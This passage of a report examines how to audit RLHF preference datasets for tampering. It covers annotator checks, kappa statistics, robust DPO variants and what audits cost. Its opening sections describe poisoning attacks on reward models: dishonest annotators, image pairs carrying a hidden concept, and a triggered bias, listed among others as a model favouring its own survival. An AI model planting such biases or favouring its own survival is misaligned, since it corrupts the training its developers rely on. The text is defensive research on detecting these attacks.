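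Adding rows is harder than reversing labels, at least in theory. In *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences*, Nika, Nöther and colleagues (2025) calculated how many comparisons an attacker would have to add to make a model follow a chosen policy. According to Yang and colleagues' summary, that number grows in proportion to the size of the original dataset. However, an attacker who wants to change one behaviour doesn't need to control the whole policy, so this requirement offers little protection against a narrow attack.

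Dishonest annotators are a more serious threat. One person could easily supply 90 false labels, and the log would match all of them. Suppose 100 annotators each judge 1,000 comparisons, and honest people disagree 25% of the time. If one annotator supplied all 90 false labels, a trusted person would have to recheck about 790 of their comparisons to detect the pattern reliably. If ten annotators supplied nine each, the same test would need about 79,000 rechecks per annotator, but each judged only 1,000 comparisons. Limiting how many comparisons one person can judge would force an attacker to recruit more people, but it would also make each dishonest annotator harder to detect.

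A corrupt auditor could ignore a mismatch or accept a forged entry. The public dice roll and the published program let anyone confirm which rows the auditor should have checked, but outsiders may not be allowed to read private conversations in the log. A second auditor, chosen by another organisation, could repeat the checks on the same rows. This would roughly double the work, and it would fail if the two auditors colluded.

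### Misleading pairs with honest labels

In *The Alignment Illusion*, Duan, Yao and colleagues (2025) attacked text-to-image models by adding poisoned pairs equal to 2% of a public dataset of about 45,000 human preferences. In the more realistic version, they assumed the attacker could submit images but couldn't influence the labels.

Each pair contained a good image and a plainly worse one, so annotators chose the good one. It looked normal to people, but tiny changes made the reward model's image-reading component treat it as similar to an image of a different, hidden concept. The reward model then learned to reward that concept whenever a related prompt appeared.

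Duan and colleagues tried six such goals on two image models with two training methods each. In 22 of the 24 combinations, the hidden concept appeared in 41–97% of images, compared with 0–27% in clean models. In one case, the share of CEO images showing bald people rose from 9% to 92%. The attack failed in the other two combinations, both involving anime-style cats on Stable Diffusion 3.5, which hardly ever drew them before the attack. On ordinary prompts, scores for image appeal and for matching the prompt changed by less than 1%.

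Three annotators who didn't know about the attack judged 120 of the poisoned pairs. Together they preferred the attacker's image in 92% of the pairs and flagged only one as suspicious. An audit that rechecked labels with fresh judgements would therefore find fewer mismatches among the poisoned pairs than among ordinary comparisons, where honest annotators often disagree at least 25% of the time.

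An audit against a log would do no better. It takes about 149 matching checks to rule out that 2% of the labels were altered. In this attack every check would match, so the auditor would correctly conclude that nobody had changed the labels.

The attacker must know which image-reading component the developer uses and must get pairs into the annotation system. A log of each image's source would help the developer remove a suspicious supplier's pairs later. The developer could also generate all the images itself, but that doesn't help if the model that generates them is biased.

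### Bias from the model being trained

In many projects, the language model being trained writes the answers that people compare. *Alignment Tampering* (Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee, 2026) shows how such a model can pass on a bias without anyone altering a label. If its better answers also tend to contain the bias, people will choose those answers for their quality. The labels record which answer people chose but not why, so the reward model can learn to reward both the quality and the bias.

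The researchers built a simple example by training Qwen2.5-7B to behave in two ways when a prompt contained the words "can you". About half the time it wrote a good answer that mentioned AI, often for no reason, and the rest of the time it wrote a poorer answer that didn't. They collected four answers to each of 5,120 prompts, asked GPT-4.1 to rank them for helpfulness and harmlessness, and paired the best answer to each prompt with the worst.

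In 41% of the resulting pairs, only the preferred answer mentioned AI, while in 0.12% only the rejected answer did. When two answers had similar content, GPT-4.1 chose the one without the keyword 79% of the time, so it did not favour the keyword itself. A human survey gave almost the same pattern as the original ranking, with only the preferred answer mentioning AI in 36% of pairs and only the rejected answer in 1.3%. People who judged the answers on their merits would therefore have produced a similarly lopsided dataset.

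A reward model trained on these pairs learned the bias. Given two similar answers to a new prompt, it scored the one that mentioned AI higher 77% of the time, even though the judge that supplied its labels usually preferred the other. Training the language model further with that reward model raised the share of its answers that mentioned AI from 19% to 100%, and DPO on the same pairs had the same result. Answer quality also rose, so a developer who tracked only quality would have thought training was going well.

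An audit would confirm this dataset as quickly as possible, because every label would match the log. Fresh judgements would mostly agree as well. The audit's claim would be true, since the original labels produce exactly the reward model the developer has. This would not be one of the 5% of cases in which an unlucky sample misses the problem, because even a full check of every row would find nothing to correct.

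When Hahm and colleagues mixed biased pairs into HH-RLHF, a 5% share was enough to produce about as much bias as the original biased dataset. They measured this by having the model write up to 16 answers and keeping the one with the highest reward. If someone had altered 5% of the labels, about 59 log checks would probably have revealed it, but no number of checks would reveal misleading comparisons that were labelled honestly.

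The same method of choosing among 16 answers amplified all nine other biases the researchers tried, including sexism, promotion of Nike, and a tendency for the model to favour its own survival. It also worked without a trigger, raising the share of answers that mentioned AI from 45% to 97%. The biased answers had to be better than the others, but a slight difference was enough to raise the share from 11% to 33%. When both kinds of answer were about equally good, the share didn't rise.

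Replacing the reward model doesn't necessarily help. The researchers tried four strong public reward models that had never seen the biased data, and all four preferred answers without the keyword when the content was otherwise similar. The biased answers still won more often, because they were better in other ways. A reward model can therefore rank every pair on an audited test list correctly and still help a biased language model become more biased.

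### What could catch it instead

A developer could test the reward model on pairs of answers that differ only in the suspected bias, as the researchers did. That test clearly showed that the first reward model favoured the keyword, but the four public reward models would have passed it. Someone also has to suspect a particular bias before writing the pairs.

Hahm and colleagues also tried to detect the problem without knowing what the bias was. They looked for prompts where the model's answers fell into two distinct groups, with higher rewards for one group. This flagged 50 of 200 prompts for the biased model and two for an ordinary one. The most common pair of words in the flagged prompts was the trigger. However, the method had a false alarm rate of 56% when used to identify individual prompts with the trigger, so it is more useful for starting an investigation than for certifying a dataset.

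Existing methods for making reward models more robust reduced the bias only by giving up much of the gain in quality. With two of them, 59% and 67% of answers were biased, but the answers beat the original model's only 64% and 70% of the time. With a third, the answers beat the original model's more than 90% of the time, but all of them were biased. Repeatedly collecting new preferences did not slow the growth of the bias until the fifth round, and improvements in quality slowed too.

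Using a different model from the one being trained to write the answers may limit the damage. When the researchers used the biased pairs to train two models that lacked the link between quality and bias, the share of answers that mentioned AI rose from 10% to 21% in one and from 11% to 15% in the other, compared with a rise to 100% in the model that wrote the pairs. The annotation log could record which model wrote each answer, so that a developer who later discovered a biased model could find and remove its comparisons.

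It isn't clear how often this happens by accident. Hahm and colleagues deliberately trained the bias into their model and say it is an open question whether it would emerge naturally. But they cite earlier work in which reward models trained to prefer truthful answers also showed a political bias, which suggests that rewarding one quality can produce another even without an attacker.

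## How does the audit compare with today's quality checks?

Companies and researchers who build preference datasets already check their labels, but nearly all of these checks take place while annotators are working. They can reveal a careless annotator or an ambiguous comparison, but rarely a label that someone changed later. An audit against a protected log looks for those later changes.

### What dataset builders check

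Lambert calls the collection of preference data one of the most opaque parts of RLHF. Most of the public detail comes from papers about released datasets. *HelpSteer3-Preference*, by Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) at the chipmaker NVIDIA, gives one of the fullest accounts. NVIDIA released 40,476 comparisons, and more than 6,400 annotators took part. Annotators needed a relevant degree to judge science answers and work experience in software engineering to judge code. Three to five people judged each comparison independently on a six-grade scale and wrote a short reason for their choice.

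The team then removed any comparison that an annotator had marked as having no valid answer. For each remaining comparison, it kept the three judgements that agreed most closely, but dropped the comparison if those three differed by more than two points. The final label was the rounded average of the three.

Many builders also hide questions with known answers among the ordinary ones. These made up 5% of the pairs in *Reward Lightning* (2026), which covers AI-generated video, and 10% in *PlaylistEval* (2026). Both projects planned to discard all the work of anyone who failed. *UniSRM* (2026), a project on synthetic speech, also excluded annotators who answered suspiciously fast or always picked the item on the left, and had other people redo their comparisons. Such rules can remove a lot of data. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* excluded 151 of 972 judgements because of incomplete pairs, failed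 attention checks or other abnormal behaviour.

Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025) concluded in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* that the answer to a hidden question should be nearly certain, because a wrong answer to a close question may be honest disagreement. The question should also look like an ordinary comparison, so that annotators can't save their effort for the tests. In their experiments with paid annotators, such questions revealed behaviour better than the usual survey checks, which instruct people to give a particular response.

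Another quality check is to show annotators the same comparison twice. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) found that this is often a better way to monitor annotators than checking their answers against an expert's, especially when opinion is almost evenly split.

Some projects rely more on expert review. For *OSReward* (2026), three graduate students independently judged each recording of an AI agent using a computer, and experienced researchers settled disagreements. The work took about 800 hours. For *HelpSteer2* (2024), an earlier NVIDIA dataset, the vendor had at least two people review every annotation.

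### Annotators who use AI

These precautions don't always ensure that a person made the judgement. Cox reported in *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (September 2026) that several contractors who helped improve OpenAI's models had lost their jobs for using AI to do the work. According to *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work* (International Business Times, 2026), they had used it for evaluation tasks. Internal rules banned ChatGPT, the writing assistant Grammarly and even AI detectors.

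Annotators' use of AI can also make a dataset look better. A good AI judge would answer most hidden questions correctly. AI judges also often agree with each other more than people do, so the reported agreement could rise if many annotators secretly consulted the same model. Like other dishonesty by annotators, this wouldn't show up in a protected log.

Data vendors can also fail to deliver what they agreed to. Lambert describes a recurring pattern in which they delivered only after the customer threatened legal or financial action.

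### Measuring agreement

Builders often summarise quality with Cohen's kappa, which measures how much two annotators agree beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e).

Here p_o is the share of items on which they agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree if each chose at random while keeping their own overall preference for one option. Suppose Ana and Ben judge the same 100 comparisons:

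| | Ben prefers y | Ben prefers z | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana prefers y | 40 | 15 | 55 |
| Ana prefers z | 10 | 35 | 45 |
| Total | 50 | 50 | 100 |

They agree on 75 comparisons, so p_o is 0.75. By chance, they would both prefer y in 0.55 × 0.50 of cases and both prefer z in 0.45 × 0.50, so p_e is 0.50. Kappa is therefore 0.25/0.50, or 0.5. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance.

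For graded judgements, builders often use a weighted kappa that penalises disagreements by the square of their size, so a two-step disagreement counts four times as much as a one-step disagreement. Fleiss' kappa measures agreement among more than two annotators.

Krippendorff's alpha (unrelated to the risk limit α) starts from disagreement instead:

alpha = 1 − D_o / D_e,

where D_o is the average disagreement between labels on the same item, and D_e is the average disagreement between labels drawn from the whole dataset, regardless of item. It can handle missing labels, any number of annotators and several kinds of scale. In the example, D_o is 0.25. The 200 labels consist of 105 for y and 95 for z, so two labels drawn at random differ with probability 2 × 105 × 95/(200 × 199), or 0.501. Alpha is therefore also about 0.50.

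Percent agreement and kappa can both be misleading when one answer dominates. In *PairPref* (2026), two annotators checked 200 pairs of test situations. One accepted all 200 and the other accepted 199, so they agreed 99.5% of the time. Chance agreement was also 99.5%, so kappa was 0. *IF-RewardBench* (2026) reports 92% agreement but a kappa of 0.67, which implies that chance agreement was about 76%.

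Filtering also raises kappa. For helpfulness ratings in *HelpSteer2*, it rose from 0.465 to 0.706 after quality control, which included removing annotators who often disagreed with others. Wang and colleagues report a weighted kappa of 0.890, but they calculated it after keeping the three closest judgements. If five people chose between two answers by tossing coins, at least three would always match, so this rule would turn random answers into a kappa of 1. The rule also raises kappa on a six-grade scale, but by less. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) reports a kappa of 0.389 for about 12,000 preference pairs in HelpSteer2, compared with the 0.878 that Wang and colleagues list for the 9,125 pairs in the filtered version.

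### Why high agreement doesn't limit tampering

No value of kappa can put a limit on the number of altered labels. If a builder calculates kappa before someone alters the file, the published figure stays the same however many labels change. Recalculating it afterwards may not help either. Suppose the file contains both Ana's and Ben's labels, and an attacker reverses all of them. Ana's and Ben's labels still agree on the same 75 comparisons, so kappa is still 0.5.

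An attacker who changes only one annotator's labels reduces agreement, but usually by too little to notice. The table applies common checks to the running example of 100,000 comparisons, assuming that honest people disagree on 25% of them. In one attack, someone alters 1,000 labels at random after collection. In the other, someone alters 100 of the 2,000 chemistry labels.

| Check | 1,000 labels altered at random | 100 labels altered in chemistry |
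|---|---|---|
| Screening and hidden questions during collection | No change | No change |
| Kappa calculated before the attack | Still 0.50 | Still 0.50 |
| Kappa recalculated on 1,000 comparisons, accurate to about ±0.05 | 0.49 on average | 0.499 on average |
| Expert spot check of 500 labels, where 125 disagreements are normal | 127.5 disagreements on average | 125.25 disagreements on average |
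| 298 random labels checked against the log | 95% chance of finding a mismatch | 26% chance |
| 59 chemistry labels checked against the log | 45% chance | 95% chance |

An expert who reviewed all 2,000 chemistry labels would do better, finding about 550 disagreements instead of 500. That is more than chance would normally produce, but the developer can conclude this only if it already knows that the rate of honest disagreement in chemistry is 25% and not 27%.

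Some existing records could work like a log. If a builder stores the individual votes separately from the final labels, a program can recalculate every label and find those that no longer match the votes. An outlier filter might also remove a single altered vote if the change was made before the filter ran.

Hidden questions could also help if the developer kept a private copy of the annotators' answers to them and compared it with the delivered file. If hidden questions made up 5% of the rows, they would almost certainly include some of the 1,000 randomly altered labels and have a better than 99% chance of including at least one of the 100 in chemistry. But a good hidden question has a clear answer, so an attacker who altered only near-ties would avoid them all. An audit prevents this by sampling from all the rows after the file is final.

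### Acceptance sampling

Acceptance sampling, long used in factories, resembles the audit more closely. An inspector checks a random sample from a batch and rejects the whole batch if the sample contains more than a set number of defects. *On Efficient and Statistical Quality Estimation for Data Annotation* (Klie, Haladjian and colleagues, 2024) traces the method to the US military's checks on delivered equipment and adapts it to annotated data.

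The inspector chooses an acceptable defect rate and a higher, unacceptable one. The sample size n and the number of defects allowed, c, must satisfy two conditions:

P(at most c defects in n, at the acceptable rate) ≥ 1 − producer's risk,

P(at most c defects in n, at the unacceptable rate) ≤ consumer's risk.

The producer's risk is the chance of rejecting a good batch, and the consumer's risk is the chance of accepting a bad one. In a strict plan, Klie and colleagues set the acceptable defect rate at 1%, the unacceptable defect rate at 3%, the producer's risk at 1% and the consumer's risk at 10%. For a large batch, these settings give a sample of about 590 labels with up to 12 defects allowed.

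Inspectors can also check items one at a time and stop once the result is clear. In simulations with CoNLL 2003, a dataset of labelled names in which 6.4% of sentences contained errors, this method took an average of about 92 inspections under the strict plan. Klie and colleagues found that acceptance sampling needed up to 50% fewer inspections than estimating the error rate with a confidence interval. They also warn that many projects choose their sample sizes arbitrarily. If inspectors find errors in 5 of 100 items, for example, the estimated error rate is accurate only to within about four percentage points.

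The consumer's risk works much like an audit's risk limit. The fixed sample of 473 rows that allows one mismatch is an acceptance sampling plan with an unacceptable rate of 1% and a consumer's risk of 5%. Factories usually set the unacceptable rate by contract or by a judgement about quality, whereas an audit derives it from the margin, as the lowest rate at which the reported outcome could be wrong.

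In the running example, suppose the inspector compares labels with the protected log. Under the strict plan, 1% altered labels is acceptable, so the file with 1,000 altered labels would pass at least 99% of the time, even though the provable margin in the linear example was only 50 labels. The file with 100 altered chemistry labels would be even more likely to pass, unless the inspector treated chemistry as a separate batch. If the data arrived in six weekly batches, each with 1% of its labels altered, all six would pass at least 94% of the time.

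If an inspector compared labels with an expert's opinion instead, the strict plan would reject every batch. With 25% honest disagreement, a sample of 590 would contain about 148 apparent defects. Acceptance sampling suits tasks with a correct answer, or preference labels that an inspector can check against a log.

### Finding bad labels during training

A developer could also look for labels that the trained model finds surprising. Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, show how little one label can reveal. Suppose someone knows the true score gap d between two answers and considers a comparison equally likely to be reversed or intact. The best possible guess from one recorded label is still wrong with probability

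1 / (1 + e^|d|).

At a score gap of 0.5, 38% of people would prefer the lower-scored answer, and at a gap of 2, 12% would. Luo and colleagues prove that identifying every reversed label requires score gaps that grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. For 100,000 comparisons, the gap must be about 11.5, where only one person in 100,000 would prefer the lower-scored answer.

Rare alterations are even harder to identify. If 1% of labels are altered and the model correctly puts y ahead of z by 2, only about 7% of the labels that favour z have been altered, and the rest are honest minority opinions.

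Luo and colleagues' method gives each label a weight between 0 and 1. A weight of 1 means full trust, 0.5 means the label is ignored, and 0 means the model learns from its reverse. Labels that the model strongly contradicts lose weight as training proceeds. A language model trained this way with 10–30% of the labels reversed performed better than one trained with ordinary DPO on the clean labels. This is impressive evidence that the method improves training, but it doesn't show that the method can count altered labels.

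Fujisawa, Adachi and Osborne (2025), in *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment*, try to count reversed labels. Their method, Hölder-DPO, multiplies each label's influence by p^γ, where p is the probability the model assigns to the label and γ is a setting, normally 2. With γ at 2, a label with a probability of 12% keeps only 1.4% of its usual influence, so a few reversed labels can't change the model much.

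To estimate the share of mislabelled data, they calculate

1 − [(1/N) Σ q_i^γ] / Σ q_i^(1+γ),

where q_i is label i's probability divided by the sum of all the probabilities. If the model gave every reversed label a probability of zero and every correct label the same positive probability, this formula would return exactly the share of reversed labels. Fujisawa and colleagues rely on a similar assumption, that a model of the clean data gives reversed labels almost no probability.

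Honest disagreement violates that assumption. Suppose a file has no altered labels, and the model gives half the labels a probability of 0.9 and the other half 0.6. With γ = 2, the formula estimates that 7% are mislabelled. That error is seven times the 1% alteration rate in the running example.

The method did well in experiments with heavy noise. On film reviews, its estimates were accurate when 10% or 20% of labels were reversed, but ranged from 24% to 44%, depending on γ, when 40% were reversed. The smallest non-zero rate that Fujisawa and colleagues tested was 10%, so these results don't show whether the method could detect a rate of 1%.

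They also estimated that about 25% of the labels in HH-RLHF were wrong. In many of the flagged comparisons, both answers gave information in response to a harmful request that a model should have refused, so annotators had no consistent way to rank them. Removing the flagged labels improved training. But honest annotators often disagree at a similar rate, so the estimate isn't evidence that anyone altered a quarter of the file.

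### Training with a known error rate

Other researchers accept that some labels are wrong and correct the loss. Fujisawa and colleagues set out one such formula. Let ℓ be the ordinary loss for the recorded label, ℓ′ the loss for the opposite label, and c the known share of reversed labels. The corrected loss is

[(1 − c)ℓ − cℓ′] / (1 − 2c).

To see why this works, consider a comparison whose true label would have loss A and whose reverse would have loss B. The expected value of the top line is

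(1 − c)[(1 − c)A − cB] + c[(1 − c)B − cA] = (1 − 2c)A.

Dividing by 1 − 2c leaves A, the loss on the true label. The errors cancel on average, but only if c is correct and each label is equally and independently likely to be reversed. An attacker who chooses which labels to reverse breaks the second condition.

Worst-case methods don't require a known error rate. In *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, Kim, Verma and colleagues (2025) start from an estimate of how many people prefer each answer and train against the least favourable nearby value. This discourages the model from being confident when opinion is divided. But the method needs several votes or a graded score for each comparison. With one yes-or-no label, as in the running example, it becomes ordinary DPO.

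### Training with an upper limit on altered labels

Yang and colleagues designed Trim-K, published in October 2026, to defend against deliberate attacks. The developer supplies K, an upper limit on the number of altered labels. The method scores each comparison by how far reversing its label could shift the gradient, then discards the K highest-scoring comparisons. A softer version keeps them but gives them less weight.

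For a linear model, Yang and colleagues prove that any K or fewer reversals can shift the remaining average gradient by at most

K · s / (N − K),

where s is the highest remaining score. They add a second term for the information lost by discarding good comparisons. If training stays within a bounded region, the two terms together also limit how far the final policy can move.

The table gives Yang and colleagues' results on 160,000 comparisons from Stanford Human Preferences, after they reversed 30% of the labels in three ways. The numbers measure the distance from a policy trained on clean labels, so lower is better. They describe the 30% rate as a severe stress test, not an estimate of real attacks.

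| Training method | Random labels reversed | Most influential labels reversed | Labels chosen to reach a target policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 0.041 | 0.155 | 0.289 |
| Loss with a known error rate | 0.010 | 0.304 | 1.079 |
| Trim-K | 0.039 | 0.018 | 0.335 |
| Ordinary DPO with a ridge penalty | 0.087 | 0.109 | 0.130 |
| Trim-K with a ridge penalty | 0.092 | 0.080 | 0.118 |

The loss with a known error rate did best against random reversals and worst against the targeted attack, although it had the correct overall rate in both cases. Trim-K worked very well when the attacker reversed the most influential labels. The targeted attack was harder because Trim-K discarded only 42% of the reversed labels. Most of the improvement against that attack came from the ridge penalty.

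A defence can also do more harm than a small attack. In a separate test on three datasets with 5% of labels reversed, every method with a ridge penalty produced a policy further from the clean policy than ordinary DPO did. A robust method may therefore not help a developer who expects 1% or less of the labels to be reversed.

### How an audit could supply K

Trim-K's guarantee fails if K is too low, and the developer throws away more good data than necessary if it is too high. Yang and colleagues tested several values of K and kept the one that performed best. In these tests 20% of labels were reversed, but only 15 of the 36 chosen values were that high. The tests also used a policy trained on clean labels, which a real developer wouldn't have. Yang and colleagues say that the chosen value doesn't estimate the number of altered labels.

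An audit could provide the missing limit. In the running example, if all 298 sampled labels match, the audit rules out 1,000 or more alterations at a 5% risk, so the limit, K, can be 999. If the planned sample were larger and every label matched, K would fall to 297 with 1,000 labels and to 49 with about 5,800. If one label in the sample of 298 didn't match, K would be about 1,600. There would still be up to a 5% chance that K was too low.

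This helps the developer even when an audit can't confirm the outcome. For example, 1,000 matching labels are too few to confirm an outcome with a margin of 50, but they are enough to justify training a new model with K = 297. The effect of tampering on that model would be limited, though the limit may be too loose to show that any particular test pair is right.

Trim-K may not help much if many comparisons are equally influential. In the earlier example with 5,000 long feature vectors and 95,000 short ones, discarding 297 long ones would leave 4,703 for an attacker to use. Discarding all 5,000 would raise the provable margin from 25 labels to 100 if the score gap stayed the same, and an unweighted audit of the remaining file would then need about 2,800 rows instead of 11,300. But the discarded comparisons may be among the most informative, and losing them could shrink the gap.

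### The checks side by side

| Check | What it detects | What it guarantees | What it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening and hidden questions | Unqualified or careless annotators | Nothing about later changes | Clear questions that look ordinary |
| Several labels with kappa or alpha | Ambiguous comparisons and inconsistent annotators | No limit on altered labels | Two or more people judging the same items |
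| Expert review | Clear mistakes | An estimated error rate, if the sample is random | Experts and a task with a correct answer |
| Acceptance sampling | Batches with too many defects | A maximum chance of accepting a batch at the unacceptable rate | A random sample and a clear definition of a defect |
| Hölder-DPO | Labels the model finds improbable | Limited influence for those labels, but no firm limit on their number | A model that gives reversed labels almost no probability |
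| Loss with a known error rate | No individual labels | The correct loss on average | The true rate and random, independent errors |
| Trim-K | No individual labels | A limit on the effect of up to K altered labels in a linear model | A valid upper limit K |
| Risk-limiting audit | Altered labels in the sample, or all of them in a full check | At most a 5% chance of confirming a wrong outcome | A protected log, a proven margin and a fair draw |

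## What would it cost?

In the running example of 100,000 comparisons, the audits need from 298 log checks to 64,000 fresh judgements. No audit of preference labels has been published, so any cost estimate has to combine what developers pay for labels with what election officials spend on audits. On those figures, a log audit with a large margin would cost much less than the labels did, and most of that cost would be preparation. An audit based on fresh judgements could cost more than half as much as collecting the dataset.

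### The price of a judgement

Lambert estimates that in 2026 a human preference label costs about $1 or more, and sometimes above $10 per prompt, while an AI judgement costs less than a cent. Developers usually buy labels in bulk, and Lambert describes a contract of about $500,000 as a small one. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a paper on building very large preference datasets, uses $0.50 per human label in its example budget.

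Much of this range comes from how long people need to read or watch the answers. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), experts compared paintings, and in *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026), people judged chatbot answers for helpfulness or harmlessness. Annotators for *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025) read a difficult question and two long answers. For *GDPval* (2025), which tests AI models on professional tasks, experts compared pieces of work from their own occupations. The last column below assumes a flat wage of $20 an hour and excludes vendor fees.

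| What people compared | Source | Time per comparison | Wages at $20 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paintings | *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* | 21–28 seconds | $0.12–$0.16 |
| Chatbot answers | *PERSONAJUDGE* | 57 seconds | $0.32 |
| Two long answers | *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* | 7 minutes | $2.33 |
| Answers about long videos | *PlaylistEval* | 7–11 minutes | $2.33–$3.67 |
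| Professional work | *GDPval* | Over an hour | Over $20 |

Actual pay can be much lower. *PlaylistEval* paid $8.23 an hour on average, or about $1.00–$1.50 per comparison. *Findings of the First Teaching Monster Challenge* (2026) paid 59 online workers about £8.17 each to compare AI-made teaching videos, or about £2 per comparison.

An auditor investigating a suspicious annotator might also want the annotator to explain their choices. In *PERSONAJUDGE*, asking people to do this aloud raised total time from under a minute to about six minutes. Marking the good and bad passages in long answers added only 9% to the time, probably because the annotators had already read the answers closely.

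### What election audits have cost

The MIT Election Lab knew of only two published reports on how risk-limiting audits had worked in practice, both from pilots in New Jersey and Rhode Island. The Brennan Center's *Risk-Limiting Audit Methods in the State of Rhode Island* covers a January 2019 pilot in which officials tried several methods and timed the steps. It uses those times to estimate the cost of a statewide audit of 500,000 ballots, covering three contests at a 10% risk limit, with labour at $20 an hour.

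| Margin | Ballots in a comparison audit | Comparison audit | Polling audit (90% chance of finishing in one round) | Audit of whole batches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 62 | $38,787 | $14,785 | $18,366 |
| 5% | 124 | $39,235 | $18,436 | $26,788 |
| 2% | 310 | $40,581 | $44,194 | $48,733 |
| 1% | 620 | $42,823 | $135,651 | $76,430 |

Preparation costs $38,339 for every comparison audit, including $30,000 to rescan all the ballots and print an identifier on each. Shein and Brown (2021) point out in *Risk-Limiting Audits* that reducing the margin from 10% to 1% adds only $4,036 to the cost of a comparison audit but $120,866 to that of a polling audit. They also note that the rescanning made Rhode Island's set-up costs unusually high. A label audit would avoid that expense if every row already had an identifier.

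The comparison audit costs about $13,000–$14,000 per contest when its total cost is split across the three contests. Auditing more contests adds little to the total, because officials took 25 seconds to read one contest on a ballot and only 62 seconds to read ten.

Each ballot in the comparison sample costs about $7.23 to check. About $6 of that pays for moving boxes in and out of storage, $1 for finding the right sheet, and less than 25 cents for reading the votes. Counting whole batches instead costs about 32 cents per ballot at a 1% margin. Checking a randomly chosen record can therefore cost over 20 times as much as checking one in bulk.

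Even bulk counting is expensive when an audit covers many ballots. According to the U.S. Election Assistance Commission's *Post-Election Tabulation Audits* (2024), most US audits examine 2% of ballots or fewer. Georgia's 2024 presidential audit, which used whole batches, covered 753,651 ballots, or about 15%. Fuller and colleagues estimate that an audit of this size would take 5,234 hours at 25 seconds per ballot, not including work on the manifest. At $20 an hour, the labor would cost about $105,000.

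People also made mistakes in the Rhode Island pilot. One audit team apparently read the wrong question on a ballot, which created a false mismatch, and someone mistyped a precinct number, which left two sampled ballots off the retrieval lists. If a label audit relies on people to compare records, a second reader would be a sensible precaution but would double the reading time.

### Five costs of a label audit

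The expected cost of an audit is approximately

c₀ + nc + qNc,

where c₀ is the set-up cost, n the number of labels in the sample, c the cost of each check, q the chance that the audit escalates to a full check, and N the number of labels in the dataset. The last term is slightly too high, because the auditor wouldn't need to recheck the sample. It may be much too high if checking in bulk is cheaper.

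To protect the log during set-up, the developer would mainly pay for changing the annotation software and arranging for an outside organisation to hold the Merkle roots. This would cost $20,000 if it took 200 hours at $100 an hour. Hashing would add little, since a computer can hash 100,000 entries in seconds. At 57 seconds per choice, staff would need about five hours to test the annotation page with 300 privately noted choices. Covering both the page and the file at a 50-label margin would require 12,000 choices, which would take 190 hours.

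The second part is building the manifest. Fuller and colleagues estimate that this takes 95–99% of total audit time for elections in large states at moderate margins. For a data file, a program can count the rows at almost no cost, and people only have to explain discrepancies. If 5,000 discarded rows had no recorded reason and each took a minute to trace, the work would cost about $1,700 at $20 an hour.

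An auditor would also have to explain labels that were changed deliberately. *Skywork-Reward-V2* reversed labels that its reward models contradicted, in a process that handled tens of millions of comparisons. Every reversed label would differ from a log of the original choices. The auditor could explain these differences cheaply by rerunning the reversal step, but only if the developer had kept the exact models and settings.

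The third part is computing the margin. For a linear reward model on a frozen network, the developer runs every answer through the network once and then does a short calculation. The voting method requires many models, but if 100 models each train on a hundredth of the data, the total training work is roughly the same as for one model. Scoring then takes more computation than training, because all 100 models have to score every answer.

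Retraining the model repeatedly to look for weak points could cost far more. *Skywork-Reward-V2* used 64 graphics processors to train its models. If such a run took ten hours at $2 per processor-hour, it would cost $1,280, and 1,000 runs $1.28 million. The developer would still have only an upper limit on the margin, which can't support an audit.

With one training run, these assumptions give a set-up cost of about $23,000. The fourth cost is checking the sample. If an outside auditor earning $60 an hour needs ten minutes to obtain, open and compare each record, c is $10, fairly close to the $7.23 for a ballot in Rhode Island. Checking a sample of more than about 2,300 labels would then cost more than the set-up.

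The fifth cost is the full check, which would cost $1 million at $10 per label. Even a small chance of a full check can therefore affect the expected cost more than the sample size does. The table shows the costs for the earlier example, which has a 1,000-label margin and a log with 100 harmless clerical faults.

| Mismatches allowed | Sample | Chance of a full check | Expected cost at $10 per check, without set-up |
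|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 26% | $262,000 |
| 1 | 473 | 8% | $87,000 |
| 3 | 773 | 0.8% | $16,000 |
| 5 | 1,049 | 0.08% | $11,000 |

The smallest sample is by far the most expensive choice here, because spending an extra $7,500 on checks reduces the expected bill by about $250,000. A developer with a perfectly clean log would waste that $7,500, but few developers could be sure theirs was clean.

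### Pricing the audits

The table shows the cost of each audit at $1 and $10 per check, excluding set-up and escalation. For a log check, $1 would pay for three minutes of clerical work at $20 an hour. For a fresh judgement, $1 and $10 match Lambert's figures for an ordinary label and an expensive one.

| Audit | Checks | At $1 each | At $10 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log, margin of 1,000 labels | 298 | $298 | $2,980 |
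| Log, ruling out 0.3% altered labels | 997 | $997 | $9,970 |
| Log, one claim that all 50 topics pass | 2,950 | $2,950 | $29,500 |
| Log, separate certificates for 50 topics | 6,750 | $6,750 | $67,500 |
| Log, margin of 10 labels | 25,900 | $25,900 | $259,000 |
| Fresh judgements, 25% disagreement, 1% altered | 64,000 | $64,000 | $640,000 |

At $1 per label, the dataset would have cost $100,000. The first log audit would add 0.3% to that if each check also cost $1, and the fresh judgements would add 64%.

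In an audit against a log, the margin affects the sample size most. Halving it from 1,000 labels to 500 roughly doubles the sample, to about 600. Lowering the risk limit from 5% to 1% has a smaller effect, raising the sample from 298 to about 460. Doubling the dataset while the margin stays at 50 labels also roughly doubles the sample.

A developer can therefore compare the cost of a better proof with the cost of the checks it would save. Raising the provable margin from 50 to 1,000 would reduce the sample from about 5,800 labels to 298. That would save about $55,000 at $10 per check, which could pay for a good deal of mathematical work or computing, but only about $5,500 at $1 per check.

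When each topic has to pass the audit, more topics require more checks. With a tolerance of 5% in every topic, dividing the same dataset into 100 topics instead of 50 would double the number of checks from 2,950 to 5,900.

The number of fresh judgements needed is much more sensitive to the margin. Halving the margin quadruples the number, from 64,000 to about 257,000, and raising the disagreement rate from 25% to 37% has a similar effect. Either change would mean paying for more than two judgements per comparison.

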